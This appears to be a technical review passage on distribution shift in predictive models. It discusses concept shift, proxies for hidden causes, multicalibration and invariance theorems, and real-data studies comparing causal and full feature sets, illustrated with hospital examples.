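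Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, relate concept shift to the error of a model that predicts the distribution of Y. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of Y given the features and the predicted one. If a case is equally likely to come from the training or the test environment, the model's errors in the two environments add up to at least twice the concept shift. A model that fits the training environment perfectly therefore has a test error of at least twice the concept shift.

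This error excludes the uncertainty that remains even with the best prediction from the given features. Dropping a feature can reduce the concept shift but increase that uncertainty, which is the same trade-off as in the table. Federici and colleagues also warn against discarding information blindly. In their example with two features, dropping one removes the concept shift, but dropping the other may increase it. In the running example, dropping A creates concept shift when the mean of A moves by 2. {A, Z} has none, but with Z alone the best prediction changes from 0 in the source to 2 in the target.

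### Do informative proxies always reduce concept shift?

Models with all available features often do at least as well in new environments as models restricted to causes, and Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounding. They call a feature informative if it is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, even indirectly, but still carries information about Y within environments when the other features are known. A proxy for a hidden cause, like Z, is a typical case.

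Their Proposition 4.3 states that adding informative features to X has four effects. The features carry more information about Y within environments, and they differ more between environments, both overall and among cases with the same outcome. The remaining claim is that concept shift falls. Its proof applies the chain rule to Y, the environment and the new feature, which gives

I(Y; E | X) − I(Y; E | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X) − I(Y; Z | X, E).

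This is the criterion above, rearranged. Concept shift falls if Z carries more information about Y in the pooled data than it does on average within environments. Reddy and colleagues argue that this inequality holds because conditioning on another variable, here E, "usually reduces mutual information". They allow an exception for a collider, a variable with two causes on the path between Y and Z, because conditioning on it can make its causes dependent. E is not a collider.

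The argument holds when the mean of U shifts. Among patients in the same hospital with the same A, the correlation between Y and Z is 0.5. If we pool equal numbers of patients from the source and shifted hospitals, this correlation rises to 0.67, because Y and Z are both higher in the shifted hospital. In the pooled data, Z therefore predicts Y partly by indicating which hospital the patient is in.

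It fails when the noise is on Z. Someone who has the pooled data but doesn't know which hospital (E) each reading came from can't tell which readings are precise. Conditioning on E therefore increases the mutual information between Z and Y, and concept shift rises above zero. E isn't a collider in this case either.

Reddy and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that environments differ only in the distribution of the hidden confounder. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) formally states a version of this assumption, in which the distribution of U may change but the distribution of the features, the proxy and the outcome given U may not. A less precise laboratory machine violates the assumption because it changes the distribution of Z among patients with the same U. Differences in recording like those at the hospitals described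 earlier also violate it, so the assumption is a strong one for hospital data.

Even under this assumption, the claim is not always true. Suppose U is −1 for healthy patients, 0 for borderline patients and 1 for ill patients. A patient has the outcome with probability (1 + U)/2, and a test Z is positive with the same probability, independently of the outcome given U. Two hospitals differ only in the distribution of U. At the first, all patients are borderline. At the second, half are healthy and half are ill.

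Without the test, a predicted risk of 50% is correct at both hospitals, so there is no concept shift. With the test, the correct prediction depends on the hospital. At the first, half the patients test positive regardless of the outcome, so the risk is 50% whatever the result. At the second, everyone with a positive test has the outcome and nobody with a negative test does. If the hospitals are equally large, adding the test raises concept shift from 0 to 0.31 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

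The test is informative in Reddy and colleagues' sense, and E is not a collider. The example's extreme probabilities keep the arithmetic simple, but small changes to them would not reverse the result. The word "usually" in the proof is therefore accurate, and the proposition is a tendency that needs further conditions to become a theorem. The proposition holds for the mean shift in the running example, where the hidden cause moves Y and its proxy together.

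The chain rule also reveals a problem in a related result, their Proposition 4.2, that a predictor should learn relationships specific to each environment when a hidden confounder shifts. When the features cause Y, the proof uses two inequalities: knowing Y does not reduce the information that the features carry about the environment, and knowing the features does not increase the information that Y carries about the environment. But the chain rule makes these two changes in information equal, so both inequalities can hold only if both changes are zero. The same is true of the reversed inequalities that the proof uses when Y causes the features. The result therefore covers only a special case, although the Simpson's paradox simulation shows that information about the environment can be valuable.

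Their experiments give the theory mixed support. In simulated data where only the hidden confounder differed between environments, adding more proxies reduced both the squared error and the concept shift, as the theory predicts. They also estimated concept shift in eight real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as hospital readmission and receipt of food stamps. For seven of the eight, the estimates were between 1.88 and 2.13, which can't be right because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information. This casts doubt on their finding that the estimated concept shift fell in 89% of comparisons when they gave more features to XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

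Whether a proxy helps also depends on whether it stands for a cause or an effect of the outcome, Y. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) studies models that have only proxies, and in which environments change the hidden variables but not the proxies' links to them. If a hidden variable is a cause of Y, a change in the environment affects Y through that variable, and a proxy for it accounts for some of the change.

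Adding an effect of Y, however, can hurt a predictor in a new environment. For example, whether an American qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, depends on their income and on rules that a state may change. If a state starts admitting people with higher incomes, being on Medicaid no longer indicates the same income as before. A predictor of income that didn't use Medicaid status would be unaffected. Eligibility is a collider between income and the rules, so conditioning on Medicaid status, a proxy for eligibility, makes income and the rules dependent.

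Mazaheri and colleagues prove exact formulas for both cases in a simplified model, where each proxy reveals either the hidden variable completely or nothing. Suppose each proxy reveals the variable half of the time, independently of the others. For a hidden cause, one proxy cuts the concept shift in half, and two cut it to a quarter. For a hidden effect that the environment also changes, concept shift is zero without proxies. One proxy raises it to half of what it would be if the predictor observed the effect directly, and two raise it to three quarters.

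## What does the information-filter result prove?

A hospital that adopts a model rarely knows how its data will differ from the developers'. Wu and colleagues therefore ask, for each level Φ, which changes of environment leave f_Φ calibrated. They describe these changes with grouping functions. Adding a feature enlarges one class of these changes and shrinks another.

### Ordinary multicalibration under covariate shift

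The forecaster who says 0.8 for rain in city A and 0.2 in city B is right about both. If 70% of the days in a new set are in city A, this forecaster's average forecast is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. That is the correct rate of rain as long as neither city's weather has changed, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the new mix of cities to get it right. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is off by 0.12, although both forecasters were calibrated on the original days.

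Michael Kim and co-authors named this property universal adaptability in 2022. Analysts usually handle covariate shift by reweighting the source data to match a particular target, so they must know the target when they make their estimate. A universally adaptable predictor is trained on the source data alone. As *Multi-CATE* (2024) explains, the predictor's estimate of the average outcome has only a small bias on any new feature distribution within a broad class. The class contains the targets whose density ratios are among the grouping functions.

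*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the bias. Suppose the predictor's average error, weighted by h, is at most α for every grouping function h in a class. Reweighting the source in proportion to any nonnegative h in the class gives a target on which the bias is at most α divided by the source average of h. For example, if h picks out a group that makes up 10% of the source, the bias on a target consisting only of that group is at most 10α. If a target's density ratio is only close to a function in the class, the bound grows with the distance between them.

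Boosting here means repeatedly searching for a miscalibrated group and correcting the predictions for it. For predictors built this way, the guarantee provably covers the functions that the search considers and also sums of those functions. A search over small decision trees can therefore protect against shifts that no single tree describes.

The extra calibration may reduce accuracy somewhat. In the simulations, boosting for multicalibration improved on the initial predictor but had a slightly higher squared error than ordinary boosting, particularly when there were many groups with few cases in each. This loss comes from limited data, so it is separate from the trade-off between accuracy and invariance.

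An unbiased average can still hide large errors for individual patients. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea to individual predictions. Let Q = E[Y | X], which covariate shift leaves unchanged, and let w(X) be the density ratio. At every X, Y − Q averages zero, so

E_T[(f − Q)²] = E_T[(f − Q)(f − Y)] = E_S[w(X)(f − Q)(f − Y)],

where T is the target and S the source. The left side is the mean squared distance from the best possible prediction. It is small if f is multicalibrated for the grouping function w(X)(f(X) − Q(X)). A good individual prediction thus requires a more complicated class of grouping functions than a good average does.

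Wu and colleagues similarly prove that, for a sufficiently rich class, a multicalibrated predictor's risk on every covered target is within 3γ of the lowest possible risk. But if the predictor has m possible values, the theorem requires its mean squared multicalibration error to be at most γ⁶/(256m²). To guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.03 with ten possible values, that error must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which no realistic dataset could verify. The theorem is more useful as a description of the ideal case, where the multicalibrated predictor is E[Y | X]. With unlimited data and only covariate shift, there is no reason to withhold a feature.

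### Groups that depend on the outcome

Ordinary multicalibration can miss errors caused by concept shift, however. In the earlier example of two equally large hospitals, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 chance of illness, while the true rates are 85% at one hospital and 95% at the other. If these patients all have the same recorded features, any grouping function of those features gives them the same weight. Their pooled illness rate is 90%, so the 0.9 prediction satisfies ordinary multicalibration.

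The density ratio between one hospital and the pool does find the problem, because it depends on the outcome too. By Bayes' rule,

p_e(x, y)/p_S(x, y) = P(e | x, y)/P(e),

which measures how over-represented hospital e is among cases with features x and outcome y. The hospital with the 85% rate supplies 85 of every 180 ill patients, or 47.2%. Its share of the pool is 50%, so the ratio for ill patients is 0.944. It also supplies 15 of every 20 well patients, which gives a ratio of 1.5. In the pool, 90% of these patients are ill, with an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and 10% are well, with an error of −0.9. The weighted average error is

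0.9 × 0.944 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.9 = −0.05.

This is exactly the gap between that hospital's true rate and the prediction.

Wu and colleagues therefore extend multicalibration to grouping functions of both the features and the outcome. A predictor f is multicalibrated in the extended sense when

E[h(X, Y)(Y − f(X)) | f(X)] = 0

for every h in the chosen class. For short, f passes h if the equation holds for that h.

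E[Y | X] passes ordinary multicalibration for every function h of the features alone, because h is constant among cases with the same X and the errors of those cases average to zero. That test therefore never gives a reason to prefer a predictor that uses less information. Once the extension lets h depend on the outcome, E[Y | X] can fail while a predictor with fewer features passes.

This happens in the running example. Given A and Y, the average of Z in the source is (Y − 3A)/2. At every combination of A and Y, half of the patients have a Z above this average, meaning that their laboratory value is higher than their age and outcome together would suggest. Being in this group is therefore unrelated to A and Y, so the predictor A is calibrated within it. The full predictor (3A + Z)/2 also increases with Z, and outcomes in this group are on average 0.49 below its predictions.

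No doctor could identify this group before knowing the outcome. But a new hospital may well have more such patients, for instance if its machine reads too high. Passing the group in the source is a way to prepare for that hospital.

A class of outcome-dependent functions can easily be too demanding. Among patients who fell ill, any forecast below 100% is too low, and among those who stayed well, any forecast above 0% is too high. More generally, suppose the class contains both the constant 1 and h(X, Y) = Y. A predictor that passes the constant satisfies E[Y | f] = f. If it also passes Y, then

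E[Y² | f] = f E[Y | f] = (E[Y | f])².

Cases with the same prediction would then all have the same outcome, which is impossible when outcomes are noisy. An analyst has to choose a class that a useful predictor can pass.

### Multicalibration and invariance are equivalent

Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that multicalibration over a certain class of grouping functions is equivalent to invariance across environments. The theorem applies when the source pools several environments, each with a positive share, and the grouping functions are the density ratios p_e/p_S, one for each environment.

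The main step is the identity

E_S[(p_e/p_S)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = k_e(v) · E_e[Y − v | f(X) = v],

where k_e(v) is how common the prediction v is in environment e relative to the pool. If v occurs in e, the left side is zero exactly when the average outcome there, among cases with prediction v, is v. Passing the density ratio for e on the pooled data is therefore the same as being calibrated in e.

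A predictor that passes all the ratios is calibrated in every environment. The average outcome given its prediction equals that prediction, so the relationship between them is the same everywhere. Conversely, if Φ is invariant, E[Y | Φ] in each environment equals the pooled average f_Φ, so f_Φ is calibrated in every environment and passes every ratio.

Wald and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that a classifier calibrated in all the training environments is exactly invariant across them. They also proved that relabeling an invariant classifier's outputs can make it calibrated in all of them without raising its squared error in any.

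Wu and colleagues restate calibration in many environments as multicalibration on a single source, and allow for approximation. If the mean squared multicalibration error is at most α, then no other function of Φ can lower the risk in any environment by more than 2√α. An error of 0.0001 therefore limits the improvement to 0.02. Approximate invariance also implies approximate multicalibration, but that bound weakens if one environment is a small part of the pool.

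The theorem establishes that Φ is invariant only when each value of Φ gives a different prediction. The running example shows why this condition is needed. The predictor A stays calibrated however noisy Z becomes. It can also be written as a function of {A, Z} that gives Z zero weight, but {A, Z} is not invariant to noise in Z. Most predictors with several features don't meet the condition. The predictor (3A + Z)/2, for example, gives the same prediction for a patient with A = 1 and Z = 0 as for one with A = 0 and Z = 3. In such cases, calibration in every environment shows that the prediction is invariant, but not that the feature set is.

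The equivalence covers the environments in the pool and some others derived from them, because a predictor that passes two grouping functions also passes any weighted sum of them. A predictor calibrated in two hospitals is therefore calibrated for any mixture of their patients, as Wald and colleagues note.

The weights can be negative, as long as the result is still a probability distribution. Suppose smokers make up 30% of the patients in one hospital and 50% in another, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. Doubling the second distribution and subtracting the first gives a hospital with 70% smokers. A predictor calibrated in the first two hospitals must also be calibrated in this one, because it can be calibrated at two different proportions of smokers only if it is calibrated for smokers and non-smokers separately.

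Theorem 4.2 proves that the continuous grouping functions a calibrated predictor passes are exactly the weighted sums of density ratios for environments in which it is calibrated. If a new hospital differs in a way that no combination of the old ones reproduces, calibration in the old ones guarantees nothing about it. To extend the guarantee to unseen environments, Wald and colleagues add assumptions, such as normally distributed features and a linear model.

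### What calibration in the target guarantees

Theorem 3.1 applies to any set of targets whose density ratios are in the class, whether or not the analyst has data from them. If f is multicalibrated with error at most α, then on every such target P

R_P(f) ≤ R_P(g ∘ f) + 2√α

for every function g. Here g ∘ f is a post-processed version of f, which replaces each prediction v with g(v). Recalibration is one kind of post-processing. If α is zero, no post-processing can improve f on any of the targets.

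When Z has extra noise, recalibrating the predictor that uses {A, Z} lowers its risk, so that predictor lacks this property. The predictor A has it because E[Y | A] is still A.

The theorem compares f only with post-processed versions of f, so it doesn't limit the error. For example, post-processing can only turn the constant predictor 0 into another constant, and 0 is the best constant in every environment where Y averages zero. If the variance of A rises from 1 to 100 while its mean stays at 0, the constant predictor still has the full guarantee, with α equal to zero, but its risk is 102. The predictor A has the same guarantee and a risk of 2.

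A low error therefore has to come from somewhere else, namely from grouping functions that force the predictor to use information.

### How the level of information divides the shifts

Theorem 4.3 connects these guarantees to the choice of features. It concerns all the continuous grouping functions that f_Φ passes on the source. Each of them is the sum of a function from a class H₁(Φ) and a function from a class H₂(Φ):

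- H₁(Φ) contains the functions of Φ and Y that f_Φ passes. They describe changes in the joint distribution of Φ and Y that leave f_Φ calibrated.
- H₂(Φ) contains the functions h(X, Y) whose source average given Φ and Y is the same constant everywhere. They describe changes in the remaining features that leave the joint distribution of Φ and Y as it was.

A function h splits into its average given Φ and Y, which depends only on Φ and Y, and a remainder. The remainder averages zero given Φ and Y, so it belongs to H₂(Φ).

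Among cases with the same Φ and Y, the error Y − f_Φ is fixed and h averages some constant C, so h(Y − f_Φ) averages C(Y − f_Φ). Since f_Φ is calibrated, its error averages zero among cases with the same prediction. C times the error therefore also averages zero among those cases, so f_Φ passes everything in H₂(Φ).

H₁(Φ) is responsible for accuracy. Any predictor f that is multicalibrated for H₁(Φ), whatever features it uses, has a source risk no higher than that of f_Φ. The paper proves this by contradiction, but a direct proof is short. The constant 1 and f_Φ itself both belong to H₁(Φ). Because f passes the constant, it is calibrated, so E[(Y − f)f] = 0. Because it passes f_Φ, E[(Y − f)f_Φ] = 0. Subtracting one from the other removes the cross term when we expand the risk of f_Φ, and we get

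R(f_Φ) = R(f) + E[(f − f_Φ)²] ≥ R(f).

Multicalibration for H₂(Φ) makes a predictor invariant across all environments with the same joint distribution of Φ and Y.

Proposition 4.5 describes how these classes change with the level of information. It replaces H₁(Φ) with a smaller class, H₁′(Φ), which contains the functions of Φ alone. These represent covariate shifts in Φ. For predictors that use only Φ, the smaller class is as strict a test as H₁(Φ), because f_Φ is the only such predictor that passes all of H₁′(Φ).

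Now let Λ be a smaller level contained in Φ, as {A} is contained in {A, Z}. The proposition consists of two inclusions:

H₁′(Λ) ⊂ H₁′(Φ)

H₂(Φ) ⊂ H₂(Λ).

The inclusion for H₁′ holds because any function of A is also a function of A and Z that doesn't depend on Z, so adding features allows more functions.

The inclusion for H₂ follows from the tower property, the rule that averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. Take any h in H₂(Φ), and let C be its average given Φ and Y. Since Λ is part of Φ,

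E[h | Λ, Y] = E[E[h | Φ, Y] | Λ, Y] = E[C | Λ, Y] = C.

So h also belongs to H₂(Λ). In a hospital, for example, if the joint distribution of age, laboratory value and outcome stays the same, so does the joint distribution of age and outcome. The converse is false, because a less precise laboratory machine changes the joint distribution of all three variables but not that of age and outcome.

A predictor that uses all of X has an H₂ class containing only constants, which correspond to no shift. A predictor that uses no features has an H₁′ class containing only constants, but its H₂ class covers every shift that leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged.

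Wu and colleagues summarise the proposition by comparing Φ to a filter. Letting more information through makes multicalibration easier for H₁, which favours accuracy, and harder for H₂, which favours invariance. A predictor that has to satisfy a combination of the two classes needs "an appropriate level of information filter".

### The shifts in the running example

The theorems assume outcomes between 0 and 1, features in a bounded region and continuous density ratios. The running example breaks these assumptions. When the mean of A moves from 0 to 2, for instance, the density ratio is exp(2A − 2), which has no upper limit. The example therefore only illustrates the theorems, but we can check each case directly from the equations for Y and Z.

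The table gives five changes from the source, and whether each source-fitted predictor is still calibrated afterwards.

| Change from the source | No features | {A} | {A, Z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of A moves | no | yes | yes |
| Only patients with A + Z above 0 | no | no | yes |
| Z gets extra noise | yes | yes | no |
| A and U become correlated | yes | no | no |
| Mean of U moves | no | no | no |

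A change in the mean of A has a density ratio that depends only on A, so it belongs to H₁′ for both {A} and {A, Z}. The constant predictor doesn't tolerate this change, because the average outcome changes.

The second change could occur at a specialist clinic that selects patients by age and laboratory value. The density ratio for this change depends on both A and Z, so the change belongs to H₁′ for {A, Z} but not for {A}. The predictor A is too low for these patients, while the full predictor is calibrated, as the earlier comparison of groups showed.

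Extra noise on Z leaves the joint distribution of A and Y unchanged, so it belongs to H₂ for {A}. By the second inclusion, it also belongs to H₂ for the predictor without features. It does not belong to H₂ for {A, Z}, which contains only constants.

A correlation between A and U changes how the average outcome depends on A, but the overall average stays at zero, so the constant predictor remains calibrated while the other two do not. This shift is in neither H₁′ nor H₂ for the empty feature set, because the correlation increases the variance of Y. The full class of functions that the constant predictor passes does cover the shift, because it requires only that the mean of Y stay the same.

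No level is robust to a shift in the mean of U. Such a shift makes all three predictors too low on average and puts the density ratio outside all three full classes.

### More features exchange one protection for another

The functions in H₁′ are also shifts, and f_Φ stays calibrated under them, so the two inclusions do not show that a predictor with fewer features is always safer. Enlarging Φ adds protection against more covariate shifts but removes protection against changes in the added features. In the table, {A, Z} tolerates the clinic's selection but not noise on Z, while {A} tolerates noise on Z but not the clinic's selection, so neither level's full set of tolerated shifts contains the other's.

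The same is true of {A} and the constant predictor, which uses no features. A change in the mean of A harms the constant predictor's calibration, while a correlation between A and U harms the calibration of {A}, so even the constant predictor is not the most robust to every shift.

The labels "accuracy" for H₁ and "invariance" for H₂ can therefore mislead. Including Z protects against changes in which patients the hospital sees, as long as Z means the same thing for those patients, whereas leaving it out protects against changes in what Z means, as long as the relationship between A and the outcome stays the same. An analyst who expects a new hospital to use the same laboratory but admit patients differently has a reason to include Z, and one who expects similar admissions but a different laboratory has a reason to leave it out.

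The inclusions also do not rank the errors in any particular environment. For instance, when Z becomes only slightly noisier, the full predictor is miscalibrated but still has lower risk than the calibrated predictor A.

A larger class of tolerated shifts is also not necessarily a more probable one. H₂ for the empty feature set includes every rearrangement of the features that leaves the outcomes unchanged, and most of these will never occur in any hospital. The proposition compares the classes only by inclusion and assigns no probabilities to the shifts in them. The analyst has to decide which shifts seem likely and choose grouping functions for them. These functions are also the input to MC-PseudoLabel, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues built on these results.

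## What happens on real data when features are added or removed?

Whether an extra feature helps in a new environment depends on which shifts occur there, so researchers have used real data to compare predictors trained on larger and smaller feature sets. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They were testing a common belief that models that use only causes of the outcome transfer better because causal relationships stay the same when other things change.

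Each task used a different kind of new environment for testing. Models that predicted whether employed adults earned at least $56,000 a year were tested on data from New England after training on data from other parts of the United States. Models that predicted unemployment were tested on people without a high school diploma, and models that predicted death in hospital were tested on intensive-care patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over.

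### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

They drew on published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. A larger set, which they called arguably causal, also included features that might plausibly affect the outcome and features that affect the outcome but might also be affected by it.

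For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and whether the person had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. Body mass index, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change how they eat and live after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and past strokes were in neither set, because diabetes raises the risk of both. For income, the causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth, while education and occupation were only arguably causal.

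The table gives the number of features in each set for four of the tasks.

| Task | Environments differ by | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | region | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Diabetes | race | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Death in hospital | insurance | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |
| Sepsis | time in intensive care | 5 | 39 | 40 |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 types of model, including neural networks and tree-based methods such as XGBoost. When the data came from several large training environments, they used 23 types, some of which look for relationships that hold in all the environments. They tried 50 settings for each type and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models this way and another 468,000 for further checks.

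### All features did best in both places

On all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new environment, up to the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features also did at least as well as models using the causal ones on all 16.

Using the smaller feature sets did not reduce the loss of accuracy between environments either. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, because the model predicted that everyone would survive.

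The size of the differences varied widely between tasks. In Nastl and Hardt's plot for income, accuracy in New England runs from about 60% to about 80%, depending on the features and the model. For diabetes, every result in the new environment lies between 82% and 84%, including that of a constant predictor that labels everyone as not having the disease. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without diabetes, is 50% for the constant predictor and below 58% for all the others. The income task is therefore a better test of which features to use than the diabetes task, where the choice made little difference.

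Diabetes was one of the 7 tasks (of 16) where models with the causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome. These models hardly used their features, so their failure is weak evidence about whether relationships between causes and outcomes are stable.

These results also depend on the use of accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, which ignores overconfidence as long as the prediction stays on the right side of the threshold. Suppose an analyst in the running example wants to predict whether Y is above zero, and Z has extra noise of variance 2.5 in the new hospital. Adding Z to A raises accuracy from 69.6% to 70.2% but raises squared error from 2 to 2.125. Adding Z increases squared error once the variance of the extra noise passes 2, but reduces accuracy only once it passes 3. A hospital that needs reliable probabilities therefore has more reason to be careful with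 extra features than these accuracy results suggest.

### Most of the gain comes from possible causes

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks from the same collection, with the same three nested sets of features. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over five random choices of settings. Group DRO trains a model to keep its error low in the group where that error is highest.

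| Method | Environment | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | familiar | 81.24 | 84.84 | 85.22 |
| XGBoost | new | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | familiar | 80.51 | 81.93 | 83.64 |
| Neural network | new | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | familiar | 80.92 | 83.76 | 78.40 |
| Group DRO | new | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |

In the new environments, XGBoost scored 7.08 percentage points higher with the full feature set than with only the causal features. The arguably causal features account for 6.80 of these points, and the remaining features add only 0.28. This is strong evidence against using only the features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence that features with no causal effect on the outcome help.

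Nastl and Hardt's results fit this reading. On 15 of their 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy in the new environment was indistinguishable between predictors using all features and those using only the arguably causal ones. For some tasks the two feature sets are nearly the same, such as sepsis, where they differ by a single feature.

The neural network's results in the last step of adding features look like the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. The extra features raised its accuracy by 1.71 points in the familiar environments and lowered it by 0.55 points in the new ones. But that drop is small for an average over five random settings, and XGBoost did not show the same pattern with the same features.

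Group DRO lost accuracy in the new environments and also lost 5.36 points in the familiar ones. The trade-off can't explain the second loss, because adding features never makes the best predictor worse in its own source environments. More likely, Group DRO fitted the extra features poorly at randomly chosen settings. When a larger feature set does worse in a new environment, an analyst should therefore first check whether it also does worse in the familiar one. If it does, poor fitting is at least part of the cause.

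Reddy and colleagues think larger sets do better because they contain proxies for hidden causes. The table is consistent with this view but can't confirm it, because a feature in the arguably causal set may help because it is a cause, a proxy or an effect.

### Features that the outcome causes

Five of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had features that were probably effects of the outcome. For unemployment, these included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year. For income, they included being on Medicaid.

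Predictors that used only these features did about as well as the constant predictor in the familiar environment on all five tasks, and did extremely badly in the new environment on two of them. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

But the proxy Z in the running example is also useless without A, and effects of the outcome may similarly depend on other features to be informative. For example, if older people tend to work fewer weeks whether or not they lose a job, a low number of weeks is more informative when the predictor also uses age.

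A change in Medicaid rules can mislead a predictor of income by breaking the link between income and Medicaid. A test in New England includes such a change only to the extent that the rules there differ from those elsewhere, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict this warning.

In a census test with a different shift, Mazaheri and colleagues trained income models on pre-pandemic data and tested them on data from 2021. Their features included commuting time, which presumably meant something different once many people worked from home. They kept only what commuting time and Medicaid status revealed about a person's level of education, instead of using those two features directly. They report that the resulting models were more robust, and sometimes more accurate, than models that used all the features or education alone.

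### Did the sorting decide the result?

Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong set, so they tested how much this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, and added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. With one exception, no reduced causal set did better in the new environment than the full set of features. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set left accuracy about the same or improved it.

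They also drew 500 random feature subsets for each of 14 tasks. Only a few significantly outperformed the full set, all on the same exceptional task.

The random subsets are a weak check for a single harmful feature. With 23 features there are about 8 million possible subsets, and one drawn at random usually leaves out many useful features along with any misleading one. The loss from leaving out the useful features can then hide the gain from leaving out the misleading one. Nastl and Hardt also removed the non-causal features and the effects one at a time, which is a better way to find a single harmful feature. Several removals caused a significant loss. For example, predictions of income in New England got worse without marital status, although Nastl and Hardt had found no research showing a causal link between marital status and income.

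The exception was a task from ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the models predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly on the first attempt, and the new environment was other schools. Every subset of features that beat the full set lacked the feature for the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so the improvement from removing it doesn't support selecting causal features.

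Nastl and Hardt don't explain this odd result, but they note that the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. Reddy and colleagues estimated a larger covariate shift for this task than for any of their other seven datasets. If the new schools taught skills that were rare in training, the models had few examples to learn from for those questions and may have relied on chance patterns. A feature can therefore hurt predictions when the training data cover too few of its values, even if its relationship with the outcome is the same everywhere.

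### Was any set of features invariant?

The case for causal features assumes that the relationship between causes and outcome stays the same. Nastl and Hardt tested this on six tasks with invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for sets of features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every training environment. On four tasks, including income and food stamps, no set passed. On a fifth, voting, the method identified no causes. The datasets are large, with over 120,000 people for income, so even small differences between regions can make a set fail the test, and the sets may have been nearly invariant. But exact invariance, which much of the theory assumes, was rare.

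Two other algorithms, which try to infer causes from statistical dependence, also rarely returned any causes. One classified a person's recent work as a cause of unemployment, though recent work is more plausibly a result.

Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that learn an invariant relationship during training, including the one Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to test them, none did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

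Social scientists may find this less surprising than machine learning researchers do. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Class size is a cause of how much pupils learn in both states, but its effect depends on other factors, perhaps including who is available to teach the additional classes. Factors missing from the data act like the hidden cause U.

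### Cases where more information did harm

Some of the clearest cases of harm come from hospitals, where a change in record-keeping can alter what a feature means. Nastl and Hardt describe a 2019 study by Nestor and co-authors, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its clinical information system, which fundamentally changed the recorded measurements. Models that used the raw records got significantly worse, while those that used clinical concepts, experts' groupings of measurements of the same bodily quantity, held up surprisingly well.

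Grouping the measurements gives the model less information without dropping any bodily quantity. Suppose the old system had two entries for heart rate, one for each device. A model given the raw records can learn that one device tends to be used on sicker patients, which may improve its predictions while that system is in use. A model given only the heart rate can't learn this, but it still works when the entries change.

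Nastl and Hardt suggest that the case might support causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships. But the concepts may not need to be causal. Heart rate can be only a symptom of the fatal condition and still be worth grouping, because it means the same thing in both systems.

Another case they describe shows that a cause can also mislead. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could treat those at low risk at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than others in these records because the hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that made their risk low. Asthma affects the chance of dying from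 pneumonia, but the sign of the relationship in the records depended on a hospital policy that was not in the model.

Knowing the hospital can also help or hurt, depending on the shift. In the sepsis task, the hospital was the only feature outside the arguably causal set. Removing it significantly lowered accuracy in the new environment, where patients had a different length of stay. Hospitals serve populations with different risks, and these differences carried over. But Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that neural networks could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in another, so this helped on new images from the same hospitals but not at a hospital outside the training data.

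In *CAFE*, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) used census data to compare several programs that build new features from old ones, for example by multiplying two columns or taking a logarithm. They trained on Californian data and tested on data from Texas and Ohio, and they also trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data. In two of these three shifts, features from GRFG, a program that searches for whatever improves predictions, did worse than the original columns alone.

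Their own program, CAFE, first estimates which columns are causes of the outcome, then favours combinations of those columns without excluding the others. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance under the three shifts. In separate tests with artificial shifts, its performance loss was about a quarter to a third of that of the strongest programs that rely on correlation. These shifts left the causal relationships intact by design, which favours a program that looks for causes, so the census results are the fairer test.

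GRFG, however, adds products of existing columns, which contain no information that the columns themselves don't. The best predictor from the original columns is therefore still the best after the products are added. But the products change which patterns a model finds easily in limited data. Because GRFG searches many combinations for the ones that work best in California, it can make the model rely more heavily on patterns peculiar to California, even when the analyst has added no new measurements.

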